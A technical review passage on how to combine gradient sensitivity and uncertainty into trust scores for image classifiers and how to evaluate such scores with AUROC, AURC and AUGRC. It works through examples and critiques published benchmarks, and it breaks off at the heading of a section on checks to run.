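GradTrust's listed area for AlexNet, 0.921, is higher than should be possible if the curve plots accuracy against the share of predictions accepted. When a network is right on a share a of the images, the area can be at most a(1 − ln a), even if the score ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. AlexNet is right on about 57% of these photographs, so its maximum is 0.89. Either the percentile bins work in an unusual way or the calculation contains a mistake, and in both cases the size of GradTrust's lead over the margin on the older networks is hard to interpret.

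## Combining sensitivity and uncertainty into one score

Unlike confidence and entropy, the gradient norm distinguishes input A from input B, but it may be low merely because the network is confident. It seems natural to combine the two kinds of signal so that a prediction must be both certain and stable to score well.

Computing a single score from sensitivity and uncertainty takes three steps: reversing signals where necessary so that a higher value always means more trust, putting them on a common scale using held-out data (labelled examples not used for training or the final test), and combining them. The choice of scale can change the ranking of predictions as much as the choice of formula.

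### Direction and scale

The gradient norm g rises with doubt, so a trust score should decrease as g increases. One simple measure that does this is the stability 1/(1 + g), which is 1 when the gradient is zero and approaches 0 as the gradient grows. A has a gradient norm of 0.516 and a stability of 0.660, while B has a gradient norm of 1.547 and a stability of 0.393. Certainty is 1 minus the entropy as a share of its maximum. That share is 0.758 for both inputs, so both have a certainty of 0.242. Averaging stability and certainty gives a combined score of 0.451 for A and 0.317 for B, which ranks A above B as intended.

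An invented prediction C has the logits (3, 1, 0) and a gradient norm of 2. Its stability is 0.333 and its certainty 0.523, so its average is 0.428, slightly below A's. Changing the input scale from 0 to 1 to 0 to 255, without otherwise changing the network or the images, would make the gradient norms 255 times smaller. The stabilities of A, B and C would become 0.998, 0.994 and 0.992, and their averages 0.620, 0.618 and 0.758. C would overtake A by a wide margin, and A and B would nearly tie, because the ranking depends almost entirely on certainty when every stability is close to 1.

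The problem arises only with two or more signals. Jiang and colleagues note that converting a single score into a probability typically doesn't change how the score ranks predictions, at least with two classes.

The usual remedy is to compare each signal with its typical values on held-out data. Dividing every gradient norm by the held-out median before computing stability gives a typical prediction a stability of 0.5, whatever the units. Replacing each value with its percentile among the held-out values stops a few enormous gradients from dominating, but it discards the size of the differences and can't break ties, which are common for label stability. With either method, the reference values should stay fixed once the score is in use. If the system rescaled each batch separately, an image's score would depend on the other images in its batch.

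### Sum, product, minimum or learned model

| Prediction | Stability | Certainty | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.660 | 0.242 | 0.451 | 0.160 | 0.242 |
| B | 0.393 | 0.242 | 0.317 | 0.095 | 0.242 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.523 | 0.428 | 0.174 | 0.333 |

The average ranks A first, while the product and the minimum rank C first. The minimum can't separate A from B at all.

In a weighted sum, such as the average, a gain in certainty offsets a proportional loss of stability, however low the stability already is. A prediction with a certainty of 1 and a stability near 0 averages about 0.5, as does a prediction with 0.5 on both, although most people would be wary of an answer that the slightest change could overturn.

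The product gives the lopsided prediction nearly 0 and the balanced one 0.25. Multiplying would be correct if the two signals were the probabilities of avoiding two independent kinds of failure, but they aren't probabilities and are rarely independent. Noise in a signal near zero can also reorder the bottom of the ranking, because a drop in certainty from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the score, just as a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 does.

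Taking the minimum scores a prediction by its worst signal. This rule depends heavily on putting the signals on a common scale, because the scaling determines which signal is worst. For A and B the worst signal is certainty, so the difference between their gradients doesn't affect their scores.

A model can learn how to combine the two signals from held-out predictions known to be right or wrong. Logistic regression, the simplest choice, computes b₀ + b₁s + b₂c from the stability s and the certainty c and converts the result into a probability that the prediction is correct. The fitted weights adjust for differences in units and can reduce the influence of a signal that only repeats the other. Logistic regression still ranks predictions by a weighted sum, so the same gain in certainty always offsets a given loss of stability. The bigger problem is that there are few mistakes to learn from.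 A network with 95% accuracy makes only about 50 in 1,000 held-out predictions. The weights may also become unsuitable once the inputs change.

### Gradients and uncertainty in one formula

Few published scores seem to combine input gradients with entropy or dropout. *Towards trustworthy digital health*, a paper in *PeerJ Computer Science*, argues that medical AI lacks a general, quantitative metric covering both uncertainty and robustness. It proposes a Trustworthiness Indicator, Φ, which compares Grad-CAM heatmaps from pairs of networks. Grad-CAM uses the gradients of a class score at one of a network's inner layers to mark the image regions that mattered most for the prediction.

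For each image and each pair of networks, the method computes the structural similarity of the two heatmaps, which runs from −1 to 1, and sets negative values to 0. It multiplies the result by 1 if both networks chose the true class and by −1 if either did not. Φ is the average of these products over all images and pairs.

The formula rates a set of networks on a labelled dataset. Because it needs the true label, it can't score a new patient's scan, even though the paper suggests displaying Φ next to each diagnosis. It also doesn't measure predictive uncertainty or how the output changes when the input does. Two networks that agree with 51% confidence count the same as two that agree with 100% confidence. The paper acknowledges this weakness and proposes weighting by confidence to fix it.

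The experiments used 13 convolutional networks, trained from scratch on photographs of skin lesions (the ISIC collection) and retinas (EyePACS). The text reports a value of 0.96 for AlexNet and DenseNet on benign lesions as an example of strong agreement. In the table of pairs, however, 0.96 is the entry for AlexNet with itself, and the entry for AlexNet with DenseNet is 0.22. For nearly every network, the entry for the network with itself matches the share of one class that it classified correctly (95.5% for AlexNet), so these entries seem to measure accuracy rather than agreement.

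To validate Φ, the paper correlates each network's average Φ with its accuracy and other standard metrics. All the correlations were below 0.25 in absolute value, which the paper presents as evidence that Φ captures something accuracy misses. But random numbers would probably have a low correlation with accuracy too. The paper does not compare Φ with MSP, test its calibration or check whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, so it does not show that Φ supplies the metric it describes as missing.

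Two methods from other areas come closer in form, though neither aims to detect mistakes. *BayesGrad* (2018), which explains the predictions of graph networks, samples different sets of weights with dropout and averages the norm of the input gradient over the samples. *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024) does something similar for a network that draws an image from a chosen viewpoint. It computes the sensitivity to the two view angles in each of 100 dropout passes and keeps the mean and standard deviation separately. The standard deviation is worth keeping because the mean hides how much the sensitivity varies between passes. For example, norms of 0.5 and 3.5 have the same mean as norms of 2 and 2.

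Some scores, such as those of Harikumar and Rana and of Lust and Condurache, avoid explicit weights by merging the signals within the procedure. The designer still chooses how to balance the signals, but does so through settings such as the strength of the blur that Lust and Condurache apply.

### Three composite scores from 2026

Three composite scores from 2026 show how these rules work in practice, although none uses an input gradient. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, use a learned model. They predict the nitrogen oxide emissions of gas turbines, which is a regression task rather than a classification task. They have operating data from 57 turbines but measured emissions from only one, so nobody can check the predictions for the other 56.

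One trustworthiness score uses four signals: the total predictive uncertainty, the disagreement within an ensemble, a confidence value that the network learns to output, and the Mahalanobis distance from the training data. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, learns to predict the size of the error from these signals. A final step maps the predicted error to a score from 0 to 100, and thresholds divide the scores into three levels.

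| Trust level | Predictions, labelled turbine | Mean error | Predictions, other turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 111,652 |
| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 128,825 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 9,346 |

The error rises as trust falls, as it should, but 99% of the labelled predictions are at the high level. Only 72 labelled predictions are at the other two levels, which contain more than half of all predictions on the unlabelled turbines. Decision trees also can't extrapolate, so the predicted error stops rising when the signals are more extreme than anything in the labelled data.

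Potts and colleagues got their most impressive result by ranking predictions by learned confidence alone. Keeping only the top 10% cut mean error from 0.202 to 0.070. They give no such figure for the composite score, so it isn't clear that adding the other three signals helped.

*Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (Yu, Niu and He, 2026) uses a weighted sum of eight signals, each between 0 and 1, to score a vision-language model's estimates of physical quantities, such as the speed of an object in a video. Each question includes a number as background information. Several signals compare the model's answer with the answers it gives when it is asked repeatedly, when it is told to reason step by step, when the video is removed, or when the number in the text is changed. Others depend on whether the answer has an extreme magnitude, whether the model refuses to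 answer, and how common the type of event is.

The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy means relative accuracy, which gives partial credit for close answers. A lower AURC is better.

| Score | Accuracy, top 30% | Accuracy, top 50% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated agreement only | 0.543 | 0.499 | 0.534 |
| Eight signals, hand-picked weights | 0.519 | 0.489 | 0.530 |
| Eight signals, equal weights | 0.437 | 0.444 | 0.566 |
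| Eight signals, learned weights | 0.407 | 0.412 | 0.598 |
| Three general signals, average | 0.468 | 0.453 | 0.515 |
| Three general signals, combined ranks | 0.491 | 0.471 | 0.513 |

The learned weights did worst. A learned model with only the three general signals had an AURC of 0.559, so the five extra signals seem to have hurt, perhaps through overfitting. Yu and colleagues also trained the learned weights on whether an answer's relative accuracy reached 0.4, a cruder target than the one they used for evaluation. Random changes to the hand-picked weights barely changed the accuracy at 50%, which went from 0.489 to an average of 0.488. Equal weights did clearly worse, so the rough priorities among the signals matter even if the exact weights don't. Repeated agreement, the simplest score in the table, still had the most accurate top 30% and top 50% of answers.

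It is debatable whether some of the signals should raise or lower the score. One of them raises it when the model's answer barely changes after someone alters the number in the text. If that number is the only clue to the real size of things in the video, a model that reasons correctly should change its answer. This may partly explain a result across 20 models. When half of all answers were accepted, the hand-weighted score rejected 95.8% of the wrong answers that had followed the altered number, but also 88.9% of the correct answers used for comparison. It did better on answers that were stable but wrong, rejecting 40.9% of them, while repeated agreement rejected 1.3%. However, it also rejected 27.3% of comparable correct answers, while repeated agreement rejected 1.4%.

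The full method accepts an answer only if the sum and three individual signals each pass their own threshold. This is a form of the minimum rule, because all the conditions hold exactly when the smallest gap between a value and its threshold is at least 0. Since each signal has its own threshold, these checks don't need a common scale.

*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (Ruffenach, 2026) combines three signals from a small language model into one score, using a weighted mean with caps. The model has random numbers in its hidden layers, so repeated passes over the same text give different predictions. The signals are the entropy, the mutual information and the flip rate, which measures how often the most likely next token changes between passes. Because the input stays the same, the flip rate measures disagreement within the model, not sensitivity to the input. The method divides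 the three signals by caps of 3.5, 0.50 and 0.35, limits each result to 1, and averages them with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It adds a penalty of 0.10 if the confidence is below 0.20.

With an entropy of 2.8, a mutual information of 0.2, a flip rate of 0.14 and no penalty, the scaled values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The uncertainty is 0.56, so a trust score defined as 1 minus the uncertainty would be 0.44.

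Caps keep extreme values from dominating the sum, but a cap that is too low hides differences between inputs. This model's average loss was 5.43 nats per token. If its probabilities are roughly accurate, its average entropy is about the same, well above the cap of 3.5, so the entropy term would equal 1 for many inputs and would not help rank them. Ruffenach tests the score as part of a controller that can also run more passes or look up text, but does not compare it with entropy alone.

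### Tuning the consistency score

The consistency score of Kalita and Singh is a plain weighted sum of label stability S and confidence deviation D:

C = αS + (1 − α)(1 − D)

The default weight α is 0.5. In the invented example with six altered copies, S is 0.833 and D is 0.057, so C is 0.888.

S and D have very different ranges. One flipped copy out of six lowers S by 0.167, while the pretrained convolutional networks had an average D between 0.057 and 0.075 on CIFAR-10. If S and D are weighted equally, a single flip therefore tends to outweigh the differences in D.

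Kalita and Singh tried five values of the weight α from 0 to 1 and used calibration data to choose the best one for each run. The average AUROC was 0.819, the same to three decimals as with α fixed at 0.5. Choosing α on the test data, which would not be a fair evaluation, raised AUROC by less than 0.001.

They also changed the definition of D, mostly because the old one could miss changes of class. If an altered copy swapped the probabilities of the first two classes, from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), tracking the original class's probability would give a change of 0.420. The total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities, would also be 0.420.

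| Definition of D | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|
| Change in the top probability | 0.819 |
| Change in the original class's probability | 0.817 |
| Total variation | 0.828 |
| Change in the top probability, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.833 |

Fixing the blind spot helped little or not at all. The best version leaves it in place and only stretches D to a wider range, and it still scores below the 0.876 that MSP reached on the same runs.

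Stretching D helped but tuning α did not, which is a little odd because a linear stretch of D produces the same ranking as some other value of α. The best α may lie between two of the five values tested, or the rescaling may also have cut off extreme values.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding a signal helps only if it adds information, and sensitivity and uncertainty often depend on the same quantity. Suppose a two-class prediction has a confidence of 0.99 and a margin whose slope is 5. The gradient norm of the probability is 0.99 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.0495, so the stability is 1/(1 + 0.0495) = 0.953. The certainty is 0.919. Both are high because the confidence is high, so if the prediction is wrong, both are misleadingly high. Using the slope of the margin instead lowers the stability to 1/(1 + 5) = 0.167.

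The overlap between sensitivity and uncertainty also limits how much noise averaging them can remove. If two signals have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either signal. Averaging halves the variance when ρ is 0 but removes only 5% of it when ρ is 0.9.

In Kalita and Singh's data, label stability and the logit margin had an average rank correlation of 0.55. After they controlled for MSP, the correlation fell to 0.07, so confidence accounts for most of it. Adding label stability to a score that already contains the margin therefore largely gives confidence more weight.

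Ruffenach's formula counts disagreement between passes more than once. Predictive entropy already includes the mutual information, so disagreement raises both of the main terms. Below the caps, 0.1 nats of disagreement add 0.1 × (0.4/3.5 + 0.4/0.50) = 0.091 to the score, while 0.1 nats of noise add 0.011. Disagreement therefore counts eight times as much as noise even though the two terms have equal weights, mostly because they are divided by different caps. The flip rate adds disagreement a third time. Yu and colleagues' sum has a similar overlap, because the answer the model gives without the video enters two of the eight signals.

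The stated weights don't show how much each component actually affects the score. The score can still be useful, since a developer may want disagreement to count for more.

### What one number hides

A consistency score of C = 0.888 can come from S = 0.833 and D = 0.057, as in the example, or from S = 1 and D = 0.223. The first prediction changed class under JPEG compression, although its confidence changed little on average. The second kept its class but its confidence varied widely, so a developer would look for a different cause. Kalita and Singh therefore always report S and D next to C, and use C only for ranking.

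The sum can also hide a faulty network. The CIFAR-10 network whose last layer was trained for only 50 steps had a consistency score of 0.945, close to the fully trained network's 0.955, and none of the definitions of D revealed its lack of confidence. In another test, Kalita and Singh left heavy dropout switched on while the network was in use. The network kept its label on only 24.9% of the altered copies, but the confidence term raised its consistency score to 0.477.

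Potts and colleagues deal with this by attaching a short report to each score. For a prediction with a trust score of 65, the report lists a learned confidence of 0.615, an ensemble disagreement of 0.080, a distance of 5.177 from the training data and no inputs outside the range of the labelled turbine. It attributes the reduced trust to moderate disagreement, moderate uncertainty and low confidence. An engineer can tell from this that the operating conditions were familiar and the reduced trust comes from the model.

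## Testing whether the score separates correct from incorrect predictions

The developer of a combined score has many choices to make, such as which slope to measure, how to rescale it and how much weight to give it. Testing whether the score picks out wrong predictions requires three separate sets of labelled data. The developer trains the network on the training set, settles every detail of the score on the tuning set, and uses the test set only after both the network and the score are final.

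The network then classifies every test input, and the developer computes the score for each prediction. The developer looks at the true labels only after this scoring, and marks each prediction correct or wrong. MSP, the margin and entropy are computed for the same predictions, so all the scores are tested on the same errors.

Kalita and Singh drew 1,000 images for tuning and another 1,000 for testing in each run. They chose the candidate values of α before looking at any test results. Before their experiments on attacked and unfamiliar images, they also wrote down five predictions, including that no consistency score would beat MSP at finding ordinary errors. The retinal dataset has only 1,000 test scans, so the tuning scans had to come from its validation split. Drusen are much rarer in that split, so settings chosen on it may not suit the test data.

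### Ten predictions in order

Suppose a score ranks ten test predictions from most to least trusted, and those ranked 4, 8 and 10 are wrong. Coverage is the share of predictions the user accepts, starting with the most trusted, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions.

| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | correct | 20% | 0% |
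| 3 | correct | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | correct | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | correct | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | correct | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | correct | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Seven correct and three wrong predictions form 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The error at rank 4 has three correct predictions above it, the error at rank 8 has six, and the error at rank 10 has seven. The score therefore puts 16 pairs in the right order, and the AUROC is 16/21 = 0.762.

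A tied pair counts as half. Ties are a problem for label stability because most predictions may share the top value. In that case, a user who wants 30% coverage can't get it from label stability alone, because the threshold accepts either all the tied predictions or none. A program that breaks ties by the order of the images in a file will still draw a complete curve, but the part covering the tied predictions is arbitrary.

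### The risk-coverage curve and its area

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column of the table against the third. It need not rise steadily. Here it jumps to 25% at the first error, sinks to 14% as more correct predictions come in, and ends at 30%, the network's overall error rate. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages:

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ (errors among the top k) / k

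The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for the ten predictions is 0.153. A random order would average 0.30, and a perfect order, with the errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10, would give 0.065. The excess AURC is the actual value minus the perfect one, here 0.088.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the same difference at each coverage. If the network's accuracy is a, a perfect order gives no errors up to coverage a, and an accuracy of a/c at any higher coverage c. At 50% coverage, the ten-prediction example is 20 percentage points short of perfect. They trace the shortfall to five sources: noise in the labels, a network too limited for the task, predictions ranked in the wrong order, a small test set, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. A new trust score for an existing network can improve only the order.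 Even the best possible score may fall well short of the perfect curve, because nothing in an ambiguous image shows whether the prediction is right.

AURC weights errors near the top of the ranking heavily. An error at rank 1 of 10 adds 0.293 to the AURC, while one at rank 10 adds 0.010. Moving the first error in the example from rank 4 to rank 1 raises the AURC to 0.337, which is worse than a random order. The AUROC is still 0.619 after this change.

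Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, therefore divide the accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of the number accepted. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, is the rate of undetected errors averaged over thresholds, and it has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The example has an AUGRC of 0.095, or 0.125 if the first error is at rank 1. A random order would give 0.15. Unlike AURC, AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

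In a test of 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an extra option to abstain, had higher accuracy and better ranking than the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout got the better AURC because DeepGamblers had made a few errors with high confidence. Jaeger and colleagues had recommended AURC two years earlier, and Paul Jaeger is also an author of this paper.

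An area under a curve combines performance across many thresholds, so it does not measure performance at the one threshold a user will choose. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, scored regions that a network had marked in street scenes, and counted a region as a failure if it did not overlap any real object of its class. One score had a higher AUROC than another (0.8420 against 0.8375), but when each score kept 90% of the regions, it also had a higher failure rate among those it kept (24.71% against 24.46%). Some of this disagreement may arise because the AUROC pools all regions, while the failure rate gives every image equal weight. When the required coverage is known in advance, the selective risk at that coverage is more useful than an area.

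### Ranking and calibration

A calibrated confidence matches how often the network is right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence into bins, commonly 15, and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, use two imaginary stock-market models to show how little calibration has to do with ranking. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every prediction gets the same confidence. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.4, but its AUROC is 1, and an investor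 using it can avoid every bad trade by ignoring predictions with a confidence of 0.4. A still has the better AURC, at 0.05 against about 0.23, because B is wrong so often at full coverage.

With two classes and a margin m, temperature scaling by a constant T turns the MSP into

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

which increases with m whatever the value of T. The ranking by MSP is therefore always the ranking by margin, and temperature scaling cannot change it. With three classes it can. The logits (2, 1, 0) give an MSP of 0.665, and (1.4, 0, 0) give 0.670. Dividing by a temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.506 and 0.502, so the first prediction is now the more trusted one. The order changed because the first prediction has one close rival and one distant one, while the second has two at the same distance, and temperature alters how much each distance counts.

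Results differ on how much this matters in practice. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers, which choose among 1,000 classes, and found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found almost no benefit with 10 or 100 classes, which agrees with Kalita and Singh's result. Temperature scaling can reorder predictions more when there are more classes, which might explain the difference.

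Rounding could also be part of the explanation. Jaeger and colleagues found that with the usual 32-bit numbers, rounding errors affected 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Many top probabilities were rounded to exactly 1 and so tied. The AUROC of MSP was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. Temperature scaling before the softmax also reduces the rounding. For their convolutional network on the same data, the extra precision made no visible difference. If a new score beats MSP by 0.05 on a vision transformer, it is worth checking that the MSP baseline was computed properly before reporting the result.

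### How a test can mislead

A higher average score for correct predictions than for wrong ones is weak evidence that the score works. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the two means differ by a fifth of that standard deviation. With 9,500 correct and 500 wrong predictions, the difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is statistically significant. But the AUROC is only 0.556, and rejecting low-scoring predictions would work little better than rejecting predictions at random.

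Comparing AUROCs across networks is risky because different networks make different errors. In the ten-prediction example, suppose a second network is identical except that it also gets the prediction at rank 9 wrong. AUROC rises from 0.762 to 0.875 because the extra error is near the bottom of the ranking, where it is easy to detect. AURC correctly gets worse, rising from 0.153 to 0.174.

Jaeger and colleagues found this in practice with ConfidNet, an extra component that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. The original ConfidNet paper reported that it had a better AUROC than dropout-averaged MSP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that result. But training with dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout system had a better AURC on both datasets.

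Galil and colleagues nevertheless prefer AUROC for comparing networks, because AURC largely reflects accuracy. For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM and has a better AURC. But EfficientNet-V2-XL can't reach 95% accuracy on ImageNet at any coverage, while the transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below half. AUROC measures what they want to compare, which is how well each network's confidence ranks its own predictions. For someone choosing a complete system, the number of errors to catch also matters, so AUGRC or the selective risk at the coverage they need is more useful. When all the scores rate the predictions of one fixed network, accuracy is the same for every score, and AUROC is a fair comparison.

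A test with few errors gives only a rough estimate of how well the score separates correct from incorrect predictions, even if the test contains many images. With 50 errors, moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by 0.02. In the example, the selective risk of 0% at 30% coverage comes from only three predictions. If the true error rate were 63%, all three would still be correct about one time in twenty.

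The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing several hundred new test sets from the existing one, each of the same size and with repeats allowed, and computing the difference in AUROC between the new score and MSP on each. Taking the difference within each draw matters because chance variation in the sampled errors then affects both scores. Kalita and Singh drew networks first, then random seeds and then images, since two runs of the same network are not independent evidence.

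Tuning even a single parameter on the test set can produce a gain. When Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 using separate validation data, temperature scaling lowered the AUROC by 0.016. When they chose it on the test data to find the best possible result, temperature scaling raised the AUROC by 0.001. A score with eight weights and a choice of perturbations can overfit the test set far more easily.

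Wrong labels distort the results most at the top of the ranking. If the error at rank 4 in the example is really a correct prediction with a wrong label, the true AUROC is 0.938 instead of 0.762, and the AURC is 0.044 instead of 0.153. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors in their CIFAR-10 comparison and found that the images were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Checking by hand only the errors that the new score ranked highest favours that score, because nobody rechecks the baselines' highest-ranked errors. The people checking should work from a list that combines the top errors of every score, without knowing which score put them there.

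### Why detecting unfamiliar images is a different test

Many papers test a score by whether it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Jaeger and colleagues object that this measures whether the score detects outliers, not whether it detects the network's errors. Under this test, marking a familiar image as trustworthy counts as correct even if the network misclassified it.

Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by working out the ideal rule for each task. The rule for avoiding errors rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is too low, while the rule for avoiding unfamiliar inputs rejects it when it is much more likely to have come from outside the training distribution than from inside. An image halfway between the cats and the dogs may be familiar but hard to classify. An image beyond all the cats, on the side away from the dogs, is unfamiliar, but the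 network may be very confident that it is a cat.

The two rules agree on some inputs, such as unfamiliar ones that fall between classes, so MSP is a reasonable baseline for both tasks. But methods that specialise in one task can reduce performance on the other. The table shows how well such methods separated a ResNet-110's correct predictions from its wrong ones on ordinary test images.

| Method | Designed for | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
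|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | baseline | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Mixup | calibration | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| Label smoothing | calibration | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Focal loss | calibration | 0.907 | 0.846 |
| Outlier exposure | unfamiliar inputs | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| LogitNorm | unfamiliar inputs | 0.888 | 0.796 |
| ODIN | unfamiliar inputs | 0.795 | 0.690 |
| Energy | unfamiliar inputs | 0.847 | 0.768 |
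| Largest logit | unfamiliar inputs | 0.850 | 0.777 |

Mixup trains on blends of two images, label smoothing gives the wrong classes a small share of the training target, and focal loss gives less weight to easy examples. Outlier exposure trains on additional unfamiliar images, and the energy score combines the exponentials of all the logits. Only focal loss on CIFAR-10 beat the baseline, by 0.005.

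The first five methods below the baseline change how the network is trained and therefore which errors it makes, so their AUROCs are not strictly comparable. ODIN, energy and the largest logit score the predictions of the same network as the baseline, so their lower AUROCs are entirely due to worse ranking.

According to Zhu and colleagues, calibration methods tend to lower the confidence of all predictions, including the correct ones, whose confidence then moves closer to that of the incorrect ones. Focal loss cut the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%, but made the ranking of correct predictions above incorrect ones very slightly worse. They propose looking for "flat" solutions in training, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and report that this improves both calibration and error detection.

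### What the large benchmarks found

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several fields that had rarely been tested against one another. These are some of their results for convolutional networks on ordinary test data, in AURC times 1,000 (lower is better).

| Score | iWildCam | BREEDS | CAMELYON | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
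| MSP averaged over dropout | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| DeepGamblers | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| Learned confidence | 95.8 | 9.71 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 5.22 | 7.27 |

The last three rows are specialised methods. All three beat plain MSP on CIFAR-10, which is often used to test new scores, but did far worse than MSP on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. On the CAMELYON tissue images, DeepGamblers had less than half of MSP's AURC. A specialised score can therefore be an improvement for a particular application, although a developer couldn't have predicted this one from the CIFAR-10 column.

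*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 scores on ImageNet networks, testing how well they detected each network's mistakes rather than unusual images. It averaged the results for each network over 77 altered or unusual test sets. Excluding the paper's own method, all 18 alternatives to MSP had a lower average AUROC than MSP on ViT-B/16 and EfficientNet-B4. On ConvNeXt-B, only one beat MSP, by 0.0002.

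Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, combines MSP with the distance to training examples of the predicted class, measured along the directions in which the network's features vary least. It raised the average AUROC by 0.0008 on ViT-B/16, 0.0045 on ConvNeXt-B and 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4. They tuned the weight between the two signals only on clean validation images, choosing it on one half and checking it on the other. Most of the altered test sets are corrupted copies of those same images, so the tuning and test data aren't fully separate, but this probably made little difference because there was only one weight to tune.

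The choice of metric also greatly affected how the nearest-neighbour trust score of Jiang and colleagues compared with MSP. Across five networks and 385 test sets in all, the trust score matched or beat MSP on 130 test sets by excess AURC but on only 17 by AUROC.

Both benchmarks show that MSP is hard to beat, but neither includes label stability or the norm of the input gradient, so a sensitivity score still needs to be compared with MSP on the same predictions.

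## Checking whether sensitivity adds anything to plain confidence

The value of sensitivity in a combined score depends on whether, among predictions with the same logits, the more sensitive ones are more often wrong. Comparing AUROCs can't establish this, because a sensitivity score with a lower AUROC than MSP could still flag errors that MSP misses, while one that matches MSP could just be a slower way to measure confidence.

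Inputs A and B from the hand-worked example are a pair of this kind. Both have the logits (2, 1, 0), but every slope is three times as steep at B. Suppose a test set contains 100 inputs like A and 100 like B, and the network classifies 134 of the 200 correctly. Any score computed from the logits alone is the same for all 200, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Sensitivity improves on this only if the network is wrong more often on inputs like B than on inputs like A. If it classifies 67 of each hundred correctly, ranking by sensitivity also gives 0.5. If it classifies 80 of the inputs like A correctly but only 54 of those like B, ranking the inputs like A above those like B gives an AUROC of 0.647.

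Such pairs can exist, because Asante and colleagues proved that high confidence does not limit steepness. Their theorem does not establish whether networks make more mistakes where they are steep.

### When altered copies are redundant

Kalita and Singh reduce the question to a testable condition. Among images with the same clean logits, meaning the logits for the unaltered image, alterations change the logits of some images more than others. If the changes within such a group are statistically independent of whether the prediction is correct, label stability and confidence deviation add no information about correctness beyond the clean logits.

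In the proof, each copy's logits are the clean logits plus the changes. These determine the copy's predicted class and confidence, which are all that label stability and confidence deviation depend on. If the changes are unrelated to correctness among images with the same clean logits, then so is anything computed from the changes and those logits. Once the clean logits are known, learning that a prediction has a label stability of 0.5 therefore doesn't change its probability of being correct.

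Ranking predictions by their probability of being correct, given the available information, yields the highest AUROC that information allows. If a prediction with a 60% chance of being correct ranked above one with an 80% chance, swapping them would on average put more pairs of correct and wrong predictions in the right order. Label stability and confidence deviation don't change these probabilities, so adding them can't improve the best ranking.

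The same argument works for gradients if the slopes of the logits take the place of the changes. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, measure how much the predicted probabilities shift when an image changes very slightly. With two classes, their measure in the most sensitive direction is

p(1 − p) ‖∇m‖²

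Predictions with the same logits have the same p, so only the slope of the margin can still vary between them. A gradient score therefore adds information only if this slope tends to differ between correct and wrong predictions with the same confidence.

If the condition fails, the scores may still not help, because label stability and confidence deviation may not capture how the changes relate to correctness. If the condition holds, consistency can't improve on the best ranking obtainable from all the logits, but another score may still beat MSP, because MSP may fall short of that ranking.

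### Three checks to run

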